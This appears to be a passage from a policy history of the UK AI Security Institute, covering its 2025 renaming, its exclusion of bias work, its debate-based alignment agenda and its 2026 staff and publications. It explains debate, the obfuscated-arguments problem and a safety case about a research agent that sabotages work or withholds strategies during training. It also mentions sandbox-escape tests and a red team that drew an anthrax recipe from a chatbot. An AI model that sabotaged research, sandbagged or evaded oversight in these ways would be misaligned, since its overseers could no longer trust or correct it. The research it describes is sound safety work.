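The announcement helps to separate the influence of ministers from that of staff. Rishi Sunak, Michelle Donelan and Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, had all left government, but Ian Hogarth still chaired the institute, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield still led research there. Any changes in February 2025 therefore probably came from the new ministers, though it is harder to attribute what stayed the same to either group.

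### An order or a description?

The government's wording of the exclusion varied over ten days. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle used the present tense in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the researchers "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they were scientists and not politicians. He used the present tense again in his written statement to Parliament on 24 February. But in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) used the press release's wording, "will not focus".

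The future tense suggests an order, while the present tense suggests a description of what staff were already doing. The description was accurate, because the institute had dropped bias from its published plans in February 2024, under the Conservatives, and Kyle was making that choice official.

He also made it much harder to reverse. In 2024, a research director who wanted to repeat the institute's career-advice test had to persuade colleagues that it was worth the time, but after February 2025 the director would have had to contradict the technology secretary.

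Kyle's argument about scientists and politicians has some merit. Whether a difference in treatment counts as discrimination is partly a legal and political question that voters might not want researchers to settle. But researchers can measure a difference, as they did in the career-advice test, and leave ministers to decide whether it matters.

In the letter, Kyle explained that his department dealt with bias through other work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", meaning remedies that address how people use a system as well as its code. The department also worked on AI assurance, the methods organisations use to check that an AI system is trustworthy. He said the aim of this work was for the whole economy to adopt AI safely and responsibly.

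This division of labour makes sense for something like recruitment software, where much depends on how an employer uses it. It works less well for frontier models, because the institute was the part of government that companies allowed to test them before release, and Kyle named no one else who would check them for bias.

### Crime, and models from any country

Kyle gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team's subjects included fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised to make such images. In Munich, Kyle cited an Internet Watch Foundation finding that reports of AI-generated abuse material had quadrupled in a year. He also described criminals who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes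 to impersonate bank officials on a video call.

In his other addition, Kyle said he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (available for anyone to download) or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public. The institute's founding paper already covered open-source systems, so only the attention to a model's country of origin was new. Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously. Earlier in the speech, he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as an example of how sudden and unpredictable innovation could be.

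The careers of the institute's recruits do little to explain either priority. None of the senior researchers Hogarth had announced came from policing or child protection. Sunak had listed fraud and child sexual abuse in 2023, but Hogarth left them out when he defined misuse a few months later. Staff working on societal impacts were considering AI-enabled crime by October 2024, so Kyle may have expanded work that had already begun. Even so, the subjects closely followed the Home Office's plans, which is some of the clearest evidence that ministers could add to the programme when they wanted to.

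Some observers saw the change as an expansion. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role extending beyond "the more existential risks". Ministers added fraud and child abuse in the same announcement that excluded bias. These are also present-day harms, but unlike bias, they involve criminals whom the state can pursue.

### "From the start"

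The government called the change a "reset" in its press release, which also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth added that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle made a similar claim to Parliament ten days later.

The earlier documents partly support them. Hogarth's first examples of risk, in September 2023, were cyberattacks and biological attacks, and three of the seven original members of his advisory board came from the security establishment. Most of the first published tests also concerned security. The UK government also wrote in the founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

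The claim leaves out the institute's earlier plans and work on bias and other societal impacts. In the founding paper, the government gave chatbots' "biased advice" as an example of harm that had already occurred, and expected the institute to run a wider range of evaluations as it grew. Hogarth hired Rumman Chowdhury to develop societal evaluations, and at Bletchley Park his staff showed ministers a test for class bias. In February 2024, he named societal impacts as one of four lines of testing.

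Meyer (2025) noted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases when transport systems or emergency services used it. The government had not mentioned discrimination in its announcement of those grants.

Security was therefore the largest part of what the institute had published, but its mandate was wider. Hogarth described its practice fairly well but left out the work it had been assigned and then set aside. Both men had reasons to stress continuity, since Kyle could then deny that he had cut anything and Hogarth could assure a new minister that the institute already did what the minister wanted.

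Loss of control doesn't fit the claim well either, because security usually means protection against an attacker, and a model can act against its operators' wishes without one. The government left this risk out of the list in its press release. Meyer, who first published his article before the speech, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the "potential for AI running amok".

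Kyle contradicted that in the speech, saying that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He repeated in the letter to Onwurah that some risks might come "from the models themselves".

Kyle based this on Yoshua Bengio's 2025 International AI Safety Report, for which the institute provided the secretariat. According to Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias and loss of control both count as malfunctions, but Kyle took up loss of control and excluded bias.

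Staff may have had some influence here. Kyle's evidence for urgency also came from the institute's test results on safeguards, chemistry and biology. A minister who relies on an organisation for his facts tends to worry about what that organisation measures. But about 100 experts worked on Bengio's report, and nobody has published an account of who drafted the speech. Kyle may simply have found the argument convincing.

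### Reactions to the renaming

The best-known objection came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who accused the government of cutting bias out of the renamed institute's scope and warned that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that inaction could turn the public against AI. Kyle had good reason to take that argument seriously, since he wanted the institute to build public trust and speed up adoption.

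Birtwistle's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had some stake in the matter because the government had named it in the founding paper as one of the organisations whose work the societal evaluations would build on.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". His main worry was training data. He argued that if the government ignored what companies used to train their models, the largest internet platforms would make those decisions for everyone. The renaming probably made less difference to oversight of training data, because the institute had never had a legal right to inspect it.

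Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Meyer asked who would now monitor bias and had received no reply when he published. The government answered in Kyle's letter, ten days after the speech. The letter shows that other programmes existed, but Kyle gave no budget, staff numbers or targets for them, so Onwurah's committee could not have judged from it whether they were adequate.

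Some critics had quite different concerns. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned on AI safety, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It explained that safety covers faults in the system itself, as in aviation or nuclear engineering, while security implies an adversary. On that definition, a move from safety to security threatened research on loss of control as well as bias. The new name is therefore some evidence against the idea that the AI safety community was steering the institute in early 2025.

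Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, conditionally welcomed the change in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. Kyle had announced that the UK institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and Khlaaf hoped this meant it would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence. She warned against superficial testing that would clear such systems too early, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

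The government had announced one of those partnerships in the same press release. Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. A different part of the department, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the agreement, but the department still sought a partnership with a company whose models its institute tested.

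### Was the change meant for Washington?

Many journalists thought Kyle was trying to please Donald Trump's new administration. Meyer wrote that Britain appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with it, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described the change as a way "to better align with the US".

The timing suggested a link to a summit in Paris the same week, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

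Kyle's choice of words also suggests an American audience. Before the official announcement, Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) had a statement in which he called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Bloomberg Law quoted the same line from a press release, but the line appears in neither the speech nor the press release on the British government's website.

The reference to freedom of speech is also odd, because the founding paper did not list it as a subject for evaluation. Kyle was ruling out work that the institute had never been asked to do. But Trump had long complained about the issue, often accusing social media companies of silencing conservatives, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*.

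The best evidence of American influence concerns a different decision, Labour's delay of a short bill that would have required companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. In The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), published on the day Kyle wrote to Onwurah, three Labour sources said that the bill would not appear before the summer. One said that Trump had put the bill in doubt because ministers didn't want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A government spokesperson replied that the government was still committed to legislation. Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Onwurah warned in March that the delay might reflect a wish to align with Washington.

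Those sources were talking about the bill. The reports on the renaming rely on timing and tone, and quote nobody in government who gave Washington as the reason. Later events make the suspicion more plausible. Rachovitsa writes that Britain and the United States later proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, and that the proposal failed. The director of South Korea's institute said of the two countries' new policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

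A wish to please Trump could explain the new name, its timing and the mention of free speech, but not why bias had disappeared from the institute's plans nine months before he won the election. It also doesn't explain Kyle's warning about losing control of AI, which Vance would presumably have considered hand-wringing.

Rachovitsa goes further and argues that both countries' institutes now focus only on security. She found that the British institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to "unequal outcomes". These edits fit Kyle's decision to exclude bias. But "only" is too strong, since the British institute continued to work on loss of control and to study AI's effects on people. In June 2026, for example, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

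### The American institute

The United States had founded its own AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration was hostile to many of its aims. The institute's director resigned in February 2025, and officials were planning cuts at NIST. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former official who had worked closely with the institute warned about the long-term consequences of being "allergic" to the word safety. Smith's *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) reports that in March NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and told them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias".

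On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table compares the new center's tasks, as given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), with what Kyle and his department announced in February.

| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
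|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Priorities | Priorities, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Foreign models | Tests of models from any country | Tests of "adversary" systems, including for hidden backdoors |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | A new team with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | A risk to study, "catastrophic" if it happened | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Left to other programmes | Not mentioned |
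| Regulation | Testing is "not a barrier to market access" | Resist "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology |

The first row is evidence against the view that the AI safety community gave the British institute all its priorities. Trump's officials had no wish to please that community and had just dropped its vocabulary, but they still chose cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Any government that asks its security officials what to fear from AI will probably get a similar list.

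The two lists are not independent, however. The American and British institutes had already jointly tested a model's biological and cyber capabilities in 2024. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the new centre as continuing the old institute's "core mission". Lutnick may therefore have inherited these subjects from people hired under Biden. But he could have dropped them, and the fact that he kept them shows that they could remain priorities without sympathetic politicians.

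The similarity does not explain the priority given to loss of control. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so he did not forbid research on it, but Rachovitsa reads "demonstrable risks" as a way of dismissing risks outside security as hypothetical. Both countries had intelligence agencies, access to the leading companies and much the same evidence about the models, but only the British government publicly kept loss of control among its institute's concerns. Britain had a minister willing to take it seriously, and researchers who knew how to study it and could tell him why it mattered.

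Money could also partly explain the difference. In November 2026 the American centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies that September to stop saying "artificial intelligence". A centre that small might have concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks whatever its staff believed. But a shortage of money does not explain why loss of control was missing from Lutnick's list of what the administration wanted the centre to do.

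## 2025: alignment research joins the programme

In early May 2025, less than three months after Peter Kyle renamed the institute, its staff published a research agenda that included alignment. In July they launched a fund to pay outside researchers to work on it. Alignment research tries to change how models behave, rather than test what they can do. If staff backgrounds influenced any of the institute's research priorities, they probably influenced this one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the agenda relied heavily on an idea he had published in 2018.

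### From measuring to aligning

The government's founding paper for the institute listed foundational safety research among its functions, alongside testing, which left some room for alignment work. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that he wanted to "look beyond evaluations", but the research he promised was meant to produce "further tools for measuring these systems and their risks" rather than to align them. He had also just appointed Irving, who was known for his debate method of alignment, so the institute's leaders knew of his interest in the field.

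In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled a meeting while he was deciding whether to take the job. He asked what he would work on, since others already had evaluations covered. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He wrote the piece partly to attract applicants, but it is still unusually direct evidence of a recruit choosing his own work.

Irving started in April 2024 and spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The institute set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams, according to *Reflections on AISI*. By April 2025 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for an alignment team.

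Benjamin Hilton became head of alignment. His Alignment Forum profile lists earlier jobs at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. His career could support the view that the AI safety community ran the programme, or that civil servants did.

### The May 2025 agenda

The AI Security Institute divided its agenda into six risk areas and three solution areas. It also planned general research on how to measure models accurately and draw out their full abilities. The table compares these areas with the four lines of testing from February 2024.

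| February 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber | Cyber misuse | Kept |
| Misuse: chemistry and biology | Dual-use science | Renamed, with no details published |
| None | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems | Kept, and extended to whether models would try to cause harm |
| Societal impacts | Human influence and societal resilience | Split and renamed |
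| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Kept, now as a solution |
| None | Control | Added as a solution |
| None | Alignment | Added as a solution |

The institute kept all four lines of research in some form. Staff had already stopped studying bias in 2024, and the new agenda did not return to it. The human influence team planned to study a related question, whether asking AI for advice on health, relationships or careers helps or harms people, but did not propose to repeat the institute's test for class bias in career advice.

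Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025. Staff planned to track how people and businesses used AI, and to look for large-scale risks such as excessive reliance on it, disruption to the labour market and failures in critical infrastructure. This was broader than most of the institute's earlier work on society, so research on AI's wider effects continued alongside alignment research.

In 2024, staff working on autonomous systems mainly asked whether a model could do something dangerous, such as copying itself. In 2025 they also asked whether it would do so, and whether it might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test. Control, one of the new solution areas, covers ways of restraining AI systems that may not share their developers' aims.

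The institute's initial aim in alignment research was to ensure the honesty of AI systems "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". Ministers rarely used such language in 2025, although Kyle had spoken of losing control of advanced systems. Superintelligence was a standard subject in the AI safety community but an unusual one for a government department.

In a post about the agenda, UK AISI's alignment team explained why it started with honesty. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous. They could also use it for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage. The team also thought honesty was easier to define than other parts of alignment. It used debate as its worked example.

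The institute's criteria explain its work on weapons better than they explain this choice. It said it favoured solutions that a government-backed organisation was best placed to deliver. A biological weapons test may need classified knowledge, but a university could work on the mathematics of debate without it. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, a view he described in 2026 as "a bad take".

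### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three were at OpenAI. Christiano later joined the taskforce's advisory board.

The alignment researchers wanted to solve the problem of supervision. Companies can train a model by having people judge its answers and rewarding the good ones, but this stops working when an answer is too complicated for people to judge. A model might then learn to give answers that only look right, and nobody would notice.

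In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system made the most useful true statement. The winner gets the reward, so each system does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can add nothing that would change the judge's mind.

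The judge only had to assess the few points that decided the argument, and did not need to know about passports or compare every possible holiday. The rules also stop the debaters from switching proposals. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali had been a good enough answer to her first proposal.

A second example shows how much a weak judge could achieve. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million and must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

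The 2018 paper includes a mathematical version of this result. Let *q* be the question, *x* Alice's statement, *y* Bob's reply and *H* the judge. Alice can win a two-turn debate if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds, meaning she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all".

A judge who can quickly check a finished answer can settle problems in the class NP without a debate. If perfect debaters argue before the same judge for enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians think PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy because real AI systems do not debate perfectly and the judges are people.

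They also ran a small experiment in which two AI debaters chose a few pixels of a handwritten digit to show the judge, a simple image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas people can lie in most arguments.

Honesty is supposed to win because, according to the paper's central claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false statement with further statements, and an opponent with a strong incentive can attack the weakest one. The paper treats this claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

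The best-known objection came from such a test, in which people played the AI debaters. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described it in 2020 as the "obfuscated arguments problem". Irving told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could succeed by giving a long argument with many plausible steps, one of them wrong, when neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

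This is a serious problem for the central claim, because a dishonest debater can sometimes build such an argument quickly even when finding the flaw would take impractically long. Irving said in the interview that "we don't have a good solution to this problem" and that it also affects other methods in which AI systems help supervise one another.

Judges can also make predictable mistakes, which a debater could learn to exploit. In experiments, debate has helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but researchers have not shown the same benefit when the debaters have little or no such advantage. Current models are also poor debaters. According to Irving, their reasoning breaks down after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours.

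### A safety case based on debate

Irving kept working on debate until he left DeepMind for the institute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which he co-wrote, appeared in November 2023, a month before the move. It describes a form of debate that needs only a limited amount of human judgement, even when the AI systems' computations are very long.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines debate with safety cases to set out an argument that an AI company might one day use. Marie Davidsen Buhl worked at both the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation, and Jacob Pfau worked at both the institute and New York University. Their co-authors were Hilton and Irving.

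The sketch concerns an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The company would train it through debate and keep training it while it worked. To argue that the agent was safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
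2. An agent that plays the game well gives honest, correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the agent's error rate low once it is at work.
4. The setting is one in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The fourth claim depends on a simple calculation. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in one session and at most one in 1,000 is bad, it would take at most about one bad action per session. If faking a convincing result needed 20 bad actions, the agent should fail unless it could spread the sabotage over several sessions. The company would reset its computers between sessions to make this harder. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not work where a single bad action could do great harm.

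Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues relied on a new version of debate, then unpublished, in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They believed this would make obfuscation a losing strategy, but only if small changes in the estimates did not affect the final answer. They had no evidence yet that this condition would hold in practice.

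Buhl and colleagues were even less sure about the first claim. A model could avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforced them, for example by always withholding a good counterargument. They wrote that they did not know how to rule this out, and concluded that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

That result is modest, but the sketch is important evidence of who shaped the programme. Buhl and colleagues wrote that their work on it formed "the basis of the alignment section" of the institute's research agenda. One idea therefore went from Irving's 2018 paper at OpenAI, through his work at DeepMind, into a government research plan. No other recruit's earlier work can be traced into the programme so clearly.

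The staff's skills also show in how they used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on alignment safety cases has borrowed the term from safety engineering but moved away from its methods. The established practice is to use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce harm, but alignment researchers, it says, have tended to write one after development to justify the system. The institute's alignment researchers started with a training method, whereas specialists in aviation or nuclear safety might have started with how a company designs and runs its systems.

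### The Alignment Project

The alignment team wanted to break these problems into smaller questions and pay specialists in other fields, such as complexity theory and cognitive science, to answer them, instead of doing all the work itself. The team thought there were enough open problems for ten times as many theorists.

The fund for this work, the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other backers included Anthropic, two Canadian research bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders.

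The British fund was large for a small field. It was worth about $20 million at launch, though some of that came from companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight work, had spent about $12 million on such projects in the previous year.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Australia's AI safety institute and Microsoft had also joined as backers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Some backers paid for projects in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of the four Canadians chosen were its researchers, and that a Canadian programme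 was funding them.

The projects went well beyond debate. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems in check, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The Alignment Project said on LessWrong, which much of the AI safety community reads, that it had deliberately chosen areas the community "currently underrates". The people running the fund knew the field well enough to have opinions about what it was missing, and they directed public money to those areas.

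They also took advice from people in that field. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, an early partner of the taskforce. Other advisers, such as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, were known for work in other fields. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, received one of the grants. This overlap shows how small the field still was, but it is not evidence of favouritism, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

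### Did anyone ask for alignment research?

No minister appears to have publicly asked the institute for alignment research in the months before the agenda. Kyle came closest in his letter of February 2025, where he accepted that some risks might come from the models themselves. This allowed staff to work on alignment but did not require it. Ministers may have asked in private, and somebody senior must have approved the £15 million.

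Kyle supported the alignment work after it had begun. At the fund's launch he said that alignment was "at the heart" of what the institute had been doing "since day one". This overstated its early role, since the institute had begun by testing models. As with security in February, he seems to have adopted what staff were already doing and described it as long-standing policy.

Ministers also favoured alignment research because they wanted AI to be more widely used. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research dealt with it directly. Ministers had wanted safe AI for the same reason in April 2023, when they first funded the taskforce. The same grants could serve both staff who worried about superintelligence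 and ministers who wanted hospitals to use AI.

In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, published in 2024, Irving said he had moved "to work on coordination instead", and two years later he still gave policy as his main reason for joining. This makes it less likely that he joined planning to steer the institute into alignment research. But his influence did not depend on such a plan, because once he was there, people asked him what needed doing, and he knew a great deal about alignment.

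Other governments and companies were also taking up alignment. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar research funding a week before the Alignment Project opened. The AI companies had their own alignment teams, and the International AI Safety Report had included loss of control among its risks. The institute might therefore have added alignment in 2025 or 2026 under any chief scientist. But much of this evidence is not independent of the institute, which designed the fund that Canada, Australia and the companies joined and provided the report's secretariat.

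None of these outside influences explains why the institute started with debate. Irving's background is a good explanation for that choice and for the early start, since a different chief scientist might have begun by studying the inside of neural networks or left alignment to the companies. It is a weaker explanation for the government's general interest in alignment.

Irving left the institute and, in June 2026, started a nonprofit with other members of the alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment organisation (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They first called it Sequent and later Resolution. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since promised it up to $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is several times the size of the fund they had run for the government.

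In February 2026, ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, the project's website listed more than £27 million in funding for over 60 projects and said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. This would fit a programme that depended on a few people who had since left, but the institute gave no reason on the site, and the breakup of its parent department, which the government announced in July, could have delayed a grant round by itself.

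Some of the institute's alignment work depended less on Irving's ideas. In March 2026 the institute was hiring for an Alignment Red Team, which its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes as a group that looks for misalignment in frontier models. This work is close to the testing the government set up the institute to do, and it would be useful even if debate never works.

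## 2026: who works there, what they publish and whom they advise

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star also ran the article, under the title *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. On its website, the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff and mentions separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably well above 100. Earlier counts, which covered only researchers, rose from one frontier specialist in June 2023 to just over 30 researchers a year later, so the technical staff has roughly tripled since.

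It is harder to tell whether the mix of people has changed. Three of the five former employers of staff that Ian Hogarth named in September 2023 belonged to the AI safety community. The AI Security Institute now advertises senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its other teams include people from Downing Street and the national security community. Neither list gives numbers, and the institute wrote both partly to impress readers, so the current group may only sound broader. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk have also worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Oxford.

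Pay still limits who applies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and The Star reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. One of them, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American educated at Harvard, could have worked in San Francisco but chose to lead a red team at the institute, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Some staff described the job as a government "tour of duty", so public service, rather than fear of human extinction, may be why they accepted lower pay.

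The leaders have more varied careers than critics of the 2023 taskforce might have expected.

| Person | Post in November 2026 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair | AI governance at OpenAI |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Political adviser, entrepreneur, prime minister's AI adviser |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer and co-director | Civil servant |
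| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Neuroscientist at Oxford |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms |

Only Leung had specialised in the governance of advanced AI before 2023, although Hogarth had warned publicly about its dangers. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher with the clearest influence on the programme, had left. Two people ran the institute in 2026, first Adam Beaumont, an interim director who had been a senior AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and then de Zoete, a former political adviser. Work on loss of control continued under both, so that priority evidently could survive without someone from the AI safety community in the top job. But both men inherited a programme and a large research staff, and neither had an obvious reason to dismantle them.

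The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. Staff still work on chemistry and biology, which are not among the examples. The institute's budget is £66 million a year.

### A year of publications

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough idea of how staff spend their time, or at least of what they are willing to publish. It listed 48 posts between 4 December 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table sorts them by the blog's label where the list gives one.

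| Label | Posts | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 13 | Partnerships, the annual review, alignment grants, AI-made images of child abuse |
| Red Team | 6 | Attacks on safeguards, cheating in tests, sabotage of safety research |
| Engineering | 5 | Secure test environments and whether AI agents can escape them |
| Human Influence | 3 | Persuasion, flattery, whether AI systems admit to being AI |
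| Chem-Bio | 2 | Safeguards for biological AI tools |
| Control | 1 | Monitoring AI agents that write software |
| Model Transparency | 1 | Whether AI systems will become harder to oversee |
| Analysis | 1 | Productivity at work |
| Known by title only | 16 | Nine on cyberattacks, cybercrime or cyber defence |

These labels are not very informative, because "Organisation" covers posts as different as an agreement with Germany and an investigation of a misbehaving model. When the posts are sorted by subject, 13 concern AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, or ways to detect and restrain them. Eight concern cyber skills, six concern people and society, two concern biology, two concern crime, and one describes an attack on safeguards. The remaining 16 are about research tools, partnerships and general news.

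Some of these choices are debatable. A test of whether an agent can break out of its sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) could count as cyber research or as research on loss of control. But moving a few posts between categories wouldn't change the result for bias, which doesn't appear in any of the 48 titles.

The number of blog posts is a poor measure of how much work went into each subject. The persuasion study, which had tens of thousands of participants, counts as one post, and so does a notice about a partnership with Microsoft. Many research papers never get their own blog post.

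The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star, so a count of its posts understates its work, especially in biology. When the New York Times visited, four experts were trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. They sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Nobody would publish the details of that test. Cyber results are easier to release, at least in summary, and they attract attention. Staff published their findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

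So the true share of work on biological weapons is almost certainly higher than two posts in 48, and the share of cyber research may be lower than it looks. The institute may also have unpublished work on discrimination, but that subject wouldn't require the same secrecy.

### Research on people and society

The institute still studies AI's effects on people, although it has dropped the label "societal impacts". Its largest published study of this kind appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg, Summerfield and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues, to find out what makes a chatbot good at changing political opinions.

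Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had not had that conversation. They also varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models had about each participant.

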